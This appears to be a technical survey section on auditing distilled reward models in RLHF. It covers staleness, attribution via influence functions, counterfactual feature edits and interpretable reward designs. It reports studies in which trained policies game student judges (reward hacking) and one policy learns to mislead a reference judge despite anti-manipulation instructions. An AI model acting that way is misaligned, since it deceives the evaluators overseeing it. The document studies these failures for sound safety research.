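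### How a student goes stale

Lee and colleagues call a reward model "stale" once the policy's responses have drifted away from the examples in its training data. A larger log would not prevent this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show. Suppose the initial policy π₁ wrote the labelled responses, and training has since turned it into π_i. Let L_π(θ) be the average loss of a student with parameters θ on pairs of responses from policy π. Training on the log finds the parameters θ° that minimise the loss under π₁, but scoring the current rollouts calls for θ*, which minimise it under π_i. By definition

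$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \geq \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

and the two sides are usually equal only at the start. The difference arises because a student can't match its teacher everywhere. It is most accurate on the kinds of response that fill its training data, and more data of the same kind improves it only there. In a simulation with a tiny reward model, the policy's true reward rose at first, then fell as the policy moved into a region where the model was wrong.

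### Why training magnifies the student's errors

Drift by itself would leave the student with errors in both directions, scoring some new responses too high and others too low. Reinforcement learning makes the overrated responses more common and the underrated ones rarer, so overestimates come to dominate the rollouts. If training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the initial policy, the best achievable policy is

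$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where r is the student's score. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the initial policy's responses opens by praising the user. The judge is indifferent to praise, but the student gives it one extra point. With β at 0.1, and other things equal, training multiplies the odds of praise by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 96% of the final policy's responses open with it.

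A log of 10,000 pairs from the initial policy would contain only about 20 such responses. Since praise doesn't affect the judge's verdicts, its rationales for those 20 may never mention it. An auditor searching the log would therefore find almost nothing about the feature that now raises the reward.

To detect this kind of exploitation during training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy's responses to a separate set of prompts every 20 steps, once with the judge that supplies the rewards and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If the two score curves diverge, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount would shift its curve up but couldn't make one curve rise while the other falls. When the training judge is a distilled student, its teacher is the obvious second judge.

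### Rewards straight from the judge

A developer can avoid staleness by using the judge itself as the reward, since there is then no student to go out of date. Google's team did this in the 2023 experiment described earlier. The policy rewarded directly by the judge won 60% of comparisons with the policy trained through a student. Against the model both policies started from, the directly rewarded policy won 74% of the time and the student-trained policy won 68%.

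Lee and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that the direct method loses nothing in distillation and that it avoids staleness. Their experiment can't separate the two, and a third explanation is also possible. The direct judge rated one summary at a time, while the student learned from comparisons labelled by the smallest PaLM 2 model, which had the strongest position bias. Averaging over both orders of the summaries would have left many of those labels close to even, giving the student little to learn from.

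Later work shows that avoiding staleness is not enough. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, using rewards from undistilled judges. Each judge received a problem and a solution, but no answer key, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. The table shows how the 0.5-billion-parameter policy changed over 150 steps with three Qwen2.5 judges.

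| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations of policy and judge for which Wang recorded it, but accuracy did not improve by more than 4 points in any of the 12 tested. The larger policy gained about 5 points when the reward was based on the correct answer instead of a judge, so the judges limited its improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward. Training exploited mistakes that the judges had been making since the first step. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that was right until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

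Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. The judges were small models, tested on one kind of problem, and they judged without reasoning first. Still, a developer who drops the student should expect the policy to exploit the judge's errors instead.

### Students with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of distilled rewards. It compares students that reason before scoring with students that score directly, all distilled from one teacher. The teacher, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, labeled responses with scores from 0 to 9 after reasoning at length. It was also the reference judge for the finished policies, so any gap between a student's scores and the reference judge's means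 the student failed to match its teacher.

The training data contained about 164,000 labelled examples. All the responses came from a pool of other models, so the log never contained the policy's own writing, even at the start. The students were Qwen3 models. The direct-scoring students had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned only the teacher's scores. The reasoning students had up to 8 billion parameters and learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the teacher's, which mostly eliminated badly formatted output.

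Each student then supplied the rewards for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies trained with direct-scoring students eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the student, but the reference judge's scores for the same policies peaked and then fell. The fall occurred with students of every size, though larger ones delayed it and allowed a higher peak. The researchers also tried penalties of four strengths for moving away from the initial policy, and none prevented the fall.

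Agreement with the teacher did not reveal the problem in advance. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement on 738 held-out examples from the same source as the training data. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which on their scale is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement.

| Student | Agreement with the teacher | Policies according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, direct | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
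| 14 billion, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the teacher | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the teacher | 89.3 | Very high scores |
| 4 billion, reasoning without the teacher's traces | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning without the teacher's traces | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The rubrics were criteria that the teacher wrote for each prompt. The student received them as input both in training and when supplying rewards. They raised its agreement with the teacher above that of either reasoning student, but policies trained on its rewards still ended up reward hacking. A student can therefore have the teacher's criteria, agree closely with the teacher on logged examples, and still give high scores to responses the teacher would score low.

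For those responses, the archive is misleading as well as incomplete. An auditor who looked up similar high-scoring examples would find the teacher's favorable critiques of them, even though the teacher would have criticized the new response.

The students in the last two rows also reasoned before scoring, but they learned to do so by reinforcement learning on the teacher's scores, without seeing its traces. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the teacher almost as often as the student that had seen the traces, but it failed. This is the best evidence so far that a student can learn something from a teacher's reasons that it does not learn from the scores. This isn't a general rule, since the small student that Zhou and colleagues trained to write critiques did worse than one trained on hard labels. Size also seems to matter, since the policies still declined with a 1.7-billion-parameter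 reasoning student, though less severely.

### High scores from a misled judge

Liu and colleagues read responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning student and found that it earned its very high scores in the table by misleading the reference judge. All of the more than 100 responses they read used the same strategy. The policy seems to have learned it late in training, because the reference judge's scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

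The researchers had already warned the judge about manipulative responses in its instructions. They revised the instructions several more times, but the judge still failed to detect the manipulation. The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy, a modified Llama model with 8 billion parameters, beat the baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing and ranked above several far stronger models. The same pattern appeared with students that compared two responses instead of scoring one. Direct scoring led to reward hacking, while reasoning led to a policy that misled judges.

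A reasoning student writes a rationale for every rollout, so its log covers every response. The teacher's log covers only the responses that the developer asks it to check. Neither kind of rationale exposed the problem here. In one judgment printed in the paper, the reference judge reasons about a response that did not do what the user asked, gives it a 9, and adds that it contains nothing adversarial. Recording the rationales did not keep the reward from being exploited, and people discovered the failure by reading the responses themselves.

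The comparison also has a confound, because the reasoning students used far more computation per score. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run them as to train the policy. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter student on shorter reasoning, results got worse:

| Teacher's reasoning effort | Average length of the student's reasoning | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
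| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort student showed the worst reward hacking. The medium-effort student produced better policies, but on average they were worse than those trained with the high-effort student. Longer reasoning gives a student both more of the teacher's reasons and more computation, so these runs don't show which one helped. The students that failed without the teacher's traces suggest that computation alone isn't enough, unless their reasoning was much shorter. A fairer test would give the direct-scoring students a similar amount of computation, for instance by averaging the scores of many of them.

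### Why a direct-scoring student worked for images

*Z-Reward* trained an image generator against a student that scored images directly. The generator improved over 10,000 training iterations, and human annotators clearly preferred the result. However, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generators trained against various image reward models learned to produce visibly flawed images that still scored highly, and that combining several rewards only partly helped.

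A language model's responses are text, like the judge's instructions, so they can influence how the judge understands its task. An image generator has much less scope to do this. This difference may help explain why nothing like the misleading responses appeared with the image generator, but it doesn't explain why the direct-scoring students of text failed, unless the policies trained against them exploited them in a similar way.

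The students' training also differed. The image teacher learned from human ratings, and its student learned a full distribution of scores for each of four qualities. In the text experiment, a language model produced all the labels, each a single overall score. Separate scores may make it harder for a policy to gain by exploiting one weakness, if the developer combines them in a way that penalizes a drop in any of them. Human ratings also tie the reward to what people want, but a student can drift even from a teacher grounded in those ratings.

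The evaluations differ even more. Annotators for *Z-Reward* compared the optimised generator with the one it started from, and the paper otherwise tracks training with the student's own scores. A text policy might also have passed these tests if its training had stopped near its peak. Other students that score text directly, such as Skywork's, have passed similar tests. Liu and colleagues saw the later fall because they checked their policies against the teacher throughout a long run.

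The difference in evaluation probably explains much of the contrast, though no experiment has isolated its effect. The two results are compatible if direct-scoring students give useful rewards for a while and then stop doing so. The human preference for the images is evidence that the rewards were good, but it doesn't show that the teacher's reasons for the labelled images also explain the scores of the new ones.

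### Labelling again during training

The standard remedy for staleness is to periodically sample responses from the current policy, have the judge compare them, and train a new student on data that includes the new labels. If the judge writes rationales, the log will also contain reasons for its judgments of recent responses.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with very small models. A reward model of 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers, and the students had 70 or 160 million. Each round added labels for responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the labeller's scores collapsed below zero for policies that moved far from their starting point. By the fourth round, scores at the same distance stayed positive, and the student's scores tracked the labeller's more closely. The gains flattened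 after about three rounds, and nothing the researchers tried eliminated exploitation entirely.

Two of their findings show that the method takes a lot of compute. Training each new student on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest or a sample, so by the fourth round the student trains on four times the original data. Policies that had already exploited a student were also hard to repair. The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from its initial state each round, which means running reinforcement learning four times. Lee and colleagues had already called repeated retraining time-consuming, and gave that as a reason to use the judge directly.

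A cheaper option is to reuse the old labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the student on the original pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the policy is now twice as likely to write the preferred response and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 6. With GPT-4.1 nano as both the labeller and the evaluator, one correction raised the policy's win rate against reference responses from 57.0% to 62.9%, and a second raised it to 70.4%.

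The weights may account for only part of the improvement. To keep them from varying too widely, the method raises them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. It also changes the penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the initial one. In a separate test on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The drawback for an auditor is that the method adds no new responses or rationales to the log.

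Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Cooper* (2025) trains the reward model and the policy together on tasks with reference answers, and reports that the updates counter reward hacking. But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which covers counselling and creative writing, a language model searched the rollouts for bad behaviour that the reward model seemed to favour. Retraining the reward model on those findings did not prevent reward hacking. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) refreshed labels for a different purpose, to keep up with a model learning to predict its own behaviour, and found no robust benefit to justify doing so.

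Even where relabelling improves the rewards, it provides rationales for only a small fraction of responses. A thousand steps of a run like NVIDIA's produce about two million responses, and four rounds of 1,000 pairs would attach rationales to 8,000 of them, or 0.4%. That may well be enough to reveal a habit that has become common, such as opening with praise, but a strategy that emerges between two rounds is rewarded for hundreds of steps before the judge evaluates any example of it.

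The new rationales are also no better than the judge that writes them, and a judge that the policy has learned to mislead will write approving rationales for responses that don't deserve them. Each set of rationales also applies to a particular version of the student. A response from step 300 was scored by the version in use at that step, so the developer has to keep every version and record which labels it was trained on and which steps it scored.

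## Tracing a student's score back to labels and their rationales

If the developer has kept every version of the student, the labelled pairs with their rationales, and the teacher, an auditor can investigate why a flattering rollout scored well. The auditor can search for the labelled pairs that most affected the score, run the teacher on the rollout, or edit the rollout and score it again.

### Ranking the labels behind a score

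Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. The direct method is to remove one labelled pair, retrain the student and see how the score changes, but that takes a full training run for every pair. Influence functions approximate the answer from a single trained model. They estimate how some number f would change if one pair counted slightly more in training:

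$$\mathcal{I}_f(d_i) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(d_i;\theta)$$

Here d_i is a labelled pair, ℓ is its loss and θ is the student's parameters. The gradient on the right describes how the pair pushes the parameters. H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts that gradient into an estimate of where the parameters would settle. The gradient on the left describes how f responds to the shift. If the product is positive, giving the pair more weight would raise f.

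The auditor should probably choose a difference between two scores as f, because the student's loss fixes only differences. One example is the flattering rollout's score minus the score of the same text without the compliment. The auditor then computes the influence of every labelled pair on f, sorts the pairs and reads the rationales of the top twenty. If those rationales praise warmth towards the user, the judge's standard may explain the difference. If they praise accuracy, the auditor can check whether the winning responses also happened to flatter. None of the attribution studies described below includes reading stored rationales, so the value of this step is still a guess.

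Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju adapted influence functions to a reward model's loss in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024). The most useful test so far is in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), by Min, Lee and colleagues. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Before training, they flipped 6.56% of the human labels to favour longer responses in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses in another. For f, they used the model's loss on a smaller set of clean pairs, in which the preferred response was concise or free of flattery. They treated a pair as suspect if giving it more weight would raise that loss.

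This ranking put a flipped pair above an ordinary one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where chance is 50%. Other ranking methods reached about 60%. The researchers also applied the length test to the original data, in which no labels had been flipped. People who checked the 100 most suspect pairs judged 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

The method is fast enough to be practical. For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, but calculating the influence scores from them took about a minute and a half. An auditor could do the slow part once and then trace many rewards.

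Min and colleagues, however, explained a loss over many pairs, while an auditor wants to explain a single reward. The formula covers both, but a single reward is a noisier target. The ranking also got worse, falling to 62%, when the clean pairs came from a different dataset than the training pairs. Rollouts also drift away from the training pairs, so attribution may be least accurate for the late responses that most need explaining.

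Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, found another problem when they used attribution to select training pairs for small reward models. They started with about 155,000 preferences from users of Arena, a site for comparing chat models, and wanted a reward model for science, mathematics and coding. When they kept only a small share of the pairs, the selection skewed towards preferences for longer responses, especially with influence functions and TracIn, a related method. An auditor investigating a length bias could therefore get a list full of pairs in which the longer response won, partly because of the attribution method.

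Calculating how each pair's weight affects the outcome through the training run itself gave better results. Reweighting the pairs this way reduced the loss on new data to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best selection method. This method requires repeated training runs, but weights learned with a small model also worked for larger ones.

### Why an influential label is not a reason

Attribution identifies labels that affected a score, but not which feature the student learned from them. In the earlier example of three students with the same log, every winner was one unit more accurate and one unit longer, and the students' weights on accuracy and length were (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If two new responses differ only by one unit of length, the gap between their scores is 0 for the first student, 1 for the second and 2 for the third.

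The simplest approximation leaves out the Hessian. The influence of a training pair on f is then the student's remaining error on that pair, 1 − σ(2), multiplied by the overlap between the two pairs' differences:

$$(1 - 0.88) \times (1 \times 0 + 1 \times 1) = 0.12$$

This value is the same for all three students. Putting the Hessian back changes the value, but it remains equal across the students because they share the same Hessian. The auditor learns that giving the pair more weight would raise the scores of longer responses, but not whether the student currently uses length at all. The pair's rationale mentions only accuracy.

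Experiments on real text show a similar gap between influence and relevance. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained some property, such as a reflexive like "himself". They kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property. The highest share was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars". For reflexives it was at most 30% in the largest model, though a keyword search found them every time. For facts, such as a country's capital, it was at most 35%.

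Many of the other sentences were related more loosely. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". An auditor should expect the same mixture in a list of influential preference pairs, including some whose rationales seem unrelated to the reward. For two of the four grammatical properties, the method worked much better when the researchers contrasted a correct sentence with an incorrect one, which supports using a score difference as f. *Concept Influence* (2026) offers another remedy for rankings that depend too much on the wording of the test case. It replaces the test case's loss with the activation of an internal direction that represents the trait of interest.

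The estimates also poorly predict what happens when a developer removes the data. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed badly in most settings. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used them to pick 2.5% of the examples that train a language model to answer questions, looking for those that affect whether it declines unanswerable ones. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects in four models. Rewriting their responses changed the behaviour strongly, and more than rewriting random examples did.

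So the rankings can help find examples worth changing even when deleting them has little effect. For preference data, the closest counterpart to rewriting an example is probably correcting its label. Min and colleagues found that flipping the most suspect labels and retraining made the reward model more accurate on their clean pairs.

Sometimes a behaviour can't be traced to a short list of training examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the public training data of OLMo 3, an open language model, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. During training on preference pairs, the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user rose from 12% to 32%. They found no example in the data of an assistant doing this. Removing the 60,000 pairs (of about 260,000) that a leading attribution method ranked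 highest did not reduce the behaviour.

The cause seems to have been a slight difference, spread across the whole dataset, between the models that wrote the preferred responses and those that wrote the rejected ones. For about half the pairs, the developers had used no judge and had marked the larger model's response as preferred. When the researchers swapped those labels and trained on them, the rate fell to 0.6%. They trained policies directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but the loss has much the same form as a scalar student's. A student could plausibly learn to reward agreement in the same way. None of the rationales would then look unusual, even those for the student's most influential pairs.

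An auditor should also check that an attribution ranking beats a simple baseline. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a small policy by giving a bonus to certain rollouts, then tried to trace the habit back to them. Ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the habit, matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. Attempts to identify individual rollouts gave different results with different random seeds, and even with a fresh sample from the same model. This test used a policy, not a reward model, but the same controls are easy to add when attributing a student's scores.

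### Asking the teacher about a sample of rollouts

The teacher can judge the new rollouts directly, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on old pairs that may not resemble them. Suppose the auditor draws 2,000 rollouts at random from a run and has the teacher compare each one with another response to the same prompt. The student ranks 120 of the 2,000 pairs the other way, a disagreement of 6%. The 95% margin of error is

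$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{2000}} \approx 0.010$$

so the rate for the whole run is about 6%, plus or minus 1 point. At Google's old price of 6 cents a label, this would cost about $120. Some of the disagreement will be the teacher's own inconsistency, which the auditor can measure by having it judge the same pairs twice.

A sample this size gives a good estimate of the overall rate but can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 0.1% of rollouts, the chance that none of the 2,000 contains it is

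$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.135$$

In a run of two million rollouts, that fault would have affected about 2,000. Lowering the chance of missing it to 1% takes about 4,600 checks. Even when the sample includes the fault, it will typically account for only two or three of the 120 disagreements, so the auditor may not notice what those cases have in common.

Sampling where faults are likely is more efficient. Reinforcement learning favours responses that the student overrates, so the auditor can start with the highest scores. If every rollout with the fault is among the top 1% of scores, those rollouts make up a tenth of that group, and 100 random checks there would miss them all less than once in 30,000 tries. The auditor still needs the random sample to estimate the overall rate, and checking high scores won't find good responses that the student scores too low.

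Influence functions can be better at finding bad labels than a capable model asked to judge again. Min and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro decide which response in each pair was more helpful, and compared their choices with the partly flipped labels. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions caught more of the flipped labels than either model did. Today's judges are much stronger, so the result might well be different now.

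Each new check can also produce a new rationale about the rollout in question. If the rationale is faithful, it explains the teacher's verdict, but not the student's score. In the egg example, both may prefer the six-minute recipe, the teacher for its runny yolk and the student for its brevity. The rationale is then wrong about the student, and further agreements can't reveal this if the better recipe is always the shorter one.

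A disagreement is more informative. If the teacher's rationale is faithful, the student either responded to something else or misjudged the same quality. To find out which, the auditor has to edit the response and see how the student's score changes. If the policy has learned to mislead the teacher, as in the experiments in the previous section, both models may approve a bad response, and the check will miss it.

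### Changing one feature at a time

Edited pairs test the student itself by comparing its scores for two versions of a response, such as one with a compliment and one without. If the versions differ only in that feature, the feature caused any difference in score, regardless of what is written in any rationale.

It is difficult to make sure that nothing else differs. *RATE* (2024) gives an example in which a language model rewrites a text so that it no longer starts with a vowel. The reward rises from −7.6 to −5.6, but the model has also corrected the typos. When it rewrites the new version to start with a vowel again, the reward stays at −5.6. The first letter had no effect, and the whole gain came from correcting the typos. The remedy is to compare the two rewrites with each other, since both have been through the same process.

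Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of responses in which one response had more of it. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three commercial language models acting as judges, and collected three human opinions on every pair.

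The models chose the version with more structure 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Some of these preferences are reasonable, because people often like lists too, but the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, and more than 50% of the time for jargon and vagueness. The judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A student that accurately copies such a judge could therefore learn to reward flattery.

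The researchers then looked for the source of the reward models' biases in 2,500 of the human-labelled pairs on which all four had trained. People had preferred the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained it. On the edited pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The models seem to have turned modest patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. This evidence is correlational and doesn't identify the labels responsible. An imbalance as small as the one for jargon would also be easy to overlook in a log.

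To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing one. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, with the original winner still preferred. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the general benchmark RewardBench barely changed. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
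|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not initially favoured sycophancy or structure more than people did. A developer should therefore compare a student's preference with that of people, or of the teacher, before training it out.

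### Newer tests and repairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, repair the student without retraining it. They use natural differences between responses, together with controlled rewrites, to find a direction C in the student's final hidden state that varies with an attribute such as length or confidence. They then remove some of that direction from the weights w of the last linear layer:

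$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

With λ = 1, the score no longer depends on that direction. The researchers limit λ so that accuracy on ordinary preferences doesn't fall too far. Across five reward models, combining several of these edits raised average accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. Further training on edited pairs reached only 54.5%.

An auditor can also edit the prompt and keep the response fixed. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests one of the Skywork reward models this way, with prompts that differ only in the user's race or gender. The reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male user. A constant bonus would cancel out in training, because the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. But for each version of the prompt, the reward model also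 gave higher scores to responses the policy had written for that version. That preference doesn't cancel out, and it rewards the policy for treating the groups differently.

Every such test needs a baseline, because a model's output also shifts with changes that should not matter. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses harmless paraphrases as that baseline. If paraphrasing a response typically moves its score by 0.3, a drop of 0.2 after deleting a compliment is no evidence that the student rewards flattery.

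The student needs only one pass per response and returns the same score each time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the auditor doesn't have to average over repeated runs, as they might with a judge. Scoring an edited copy of all two million rollouts would take about as much computation as scoring the originals did. A program can make simple edits, such as deleting an opening compliment, with almost no computation. Subtler rewrites need a language model, but even in 2024 the rewrites and second rewrites of 25,000 film reviews for *RATE* cost only about $60. So an auditor who suspects a particular fault can test every rollout that shows it, even if it affects only one in a thousand.

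The auditor still has to suspect the right feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of this search by proposing reasons for a reward model's preferences and keeping those that pass tests with edited responses. It identified six ways a policy might exploit the reward models. Exhaustive token search, described earlier, can also turn up preferences that nobody thought to look for. The archive is another source of candidates, since the auditor can edit responses to test each quality that the rationales often mention. The rationales don't have to be faithful for this purpose, because the auditor uses the student's scores to check whether a feature matters. But the auditor won't find features in the archive that the judge never mentioned, including any that the student inherited from its base model.

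Once a test has shown that the student rewards a feature, such as a compliment, the auditor can give the same edited pairs to the teacher. If adding the compliment also makes the teacher favor a response, the fault probably came from the labels. If not, it more likely arose in distillation. This comparison needs only the teacher's verdicts, so unlike the earlier method of locating a fault from the archive, it works even if the log contains no rationales.

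## Cheap reward models that keep part of the explanation

The audits described so far start from a student that returns one unexplained number. A developer can instead choose a low-compute reward model whose output or workings are easier to read. Several such designs each keep some of the five things an auditor may want: provenance, the standard, a reason for a particular reward, a way to contest that reward, and a way to change the standard.

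### Students that write a critique first

Zhou and colleagues trained a small version of Critique-out-Loud (CLoud), a 2024 design for students that write critiques, and it did poorly. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without a stronger teacher.

In their method, Critic-RM, the model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers discard pairs whose average scores contradict the human preference. In the better of two versions, they then keep the two critiques of each response that the model itself rates highest. Training concentrates on writing critiques and shifts to predicting rewards in the final pass. These are the results on RewardBench for students trained on the same pairs:

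| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain scalar model | 86.4% |
| CLoud | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM | 90.5% |
| Critic-RM, average of 32 critiques | 91.0% |

Yu and colleagues list longer inference time as a limitation, and averaging 32 critiques means generating about 32 times as much text. *MM-RLHF* (2025) applies a similar design to models that handle images as well as text. Its training data included human annotations, but these were too brief to improve the student much until the developers expanded them.

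A student's own critique is about the response being scored, unlike old rationales, which are about other responses. It still has to pass the same faithfulness tests as a judge's critique. The scoring layer uses the whole text, including the response, so length can raise the score even if the critique never mentions it. Critic-RM's filter doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether a critique's score agrees with the human preference. The critiques did well on a test of whether they correctly identify errors, but a correct critique may have had little effect on the reward.

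An auditor can measure that effect. For the egg question, the auditor could keep the response, replace the critique "eleven minutes sets the yolk hard" with one that approves the timing, and rescore. The next test would be to restore the original critique, pad the response, and rescore. If only the padding changes the score, the critique doesn't explain it. Both tests take little compute because the student doesn't have to write anything.

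In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduce computation with a judge that doesn't write its critique in words. It receives a rubric and two responses, and replaces an assessment of 582 to 721 tokens with 64 to 79 steps, each a weighted mixture of many tokens' internal representations. With five votes per comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version ran 6.1 to 7.0 times faster than a judge trained to write the same assessments. It averaged 69.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for the judge that wrote them out.

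The rubric still controls this judge. When the researchers changed one criterion to favour a particular response, the log-odds of choosing that response rose by 4.58 on average. When they restored the original rubric but reused the steps generated under the edited one, the increase was still 2.75, so much of the criterion's effect comes through the steps.

A separate interpreter model turns the steps back into text. It recovered the teacher's findings on every criterion in 94% of test records, but the steps in that test came from the teacher's written assessments, not from the judge running on its own. A version of the interpreter given no steps did so in only 19% of records. Its wording still overlapped with the teacher's by 63%, compared with 79% for the version given the steps, so a reader could easily mistake its text for a record of the judgment.

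### Students that return several named scores

A student can also return a separate score for each of several qualities, as the *Z-Reward* student does for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and match to the prompt. This takes almost no extra computation, because each score is one output token. It need not reduce accuracy either. SteerLM-RM, a 70-billion-parameter model of this type for text, scores 88.8% on RewardBench, though its training data differ from those of the models in the table above. The main difficulty is collecting the ratings, which require more labour and more precise instructions than preferences, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

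Suppose the reward is the plain average of four scores. One image gets 2.0 for realism, 4.5 for aesthetics, 4.0 for plausibility and 4.5 for its match to the prompt, so its reward is 3.75. Another gets 4.0 for realism and has the same other three scores, so its reward is 4.25. The 0.5 difference comes entirely from the realism score. A reader can see that this score lowered the first image's reward, but not whether it was low because of waxy skin, strange lighting or something unrelated to realism.

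The name "realism" describes the ratings the developer used to train that output, but not necessarily what the output measures. If the images rated realistic were usually also sharp, the student could match the ratings by measuring sharpness. Annotators may also rate attractive images higher on everything, in which case all four scores would partly reflect aesthetics. To check the label, an auditor can blur an image slightly or add a sixth finger to a hand and see which scores change.

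With named scores, a developer can also make realism count for more by raising its weight, then recalculate every past reward exactly. Changing what "realism" means still requires new ratings and retraining.

### Judges turned into programs

Another option is to have a language model write its judging rules as code once, then run the code on every response. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) introduced a system called PAJAMA that does this. GPT-4o wrote 52 Python programs covering structure, relevance, readability, bias, factuality and safety. One program might count words such as "therefore" and "however" as signs of good structure. Each program scores two responses and votes for one. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is from its agreement with the others, and weights its vote accordingly. Programs for factuality and safety can call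 small trained classifiers, so not every part of the system is readable.

On one dataset, Prometheus, accuracy rose from about 59% with three programs to 82.2% with all 52. Generating the programs cost 5.3 cents, compared with an estimated $133 to $300 for labelling each of three datasets with GPT-4o. Students trained on the programs' labels were weaker overall than students trained on labels from GPT models. They trailed by 11 to 28 points on RewardBench's ordinary chat and reasoning questions for all three datasets. On its difficult chat questions, they scored 2.2 and 8.7 points higher for two of the datasets and 10.5 points lower for the third.

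Readable rules also make some faults easy to find. Each program in this version scores the two responses separately, so their order should not matter, but swapping them changed 14% of the system's verdicts. The published voting rule may be the cause, because a program votes for the first response only if that response scores higher, so every tie goes to the second.

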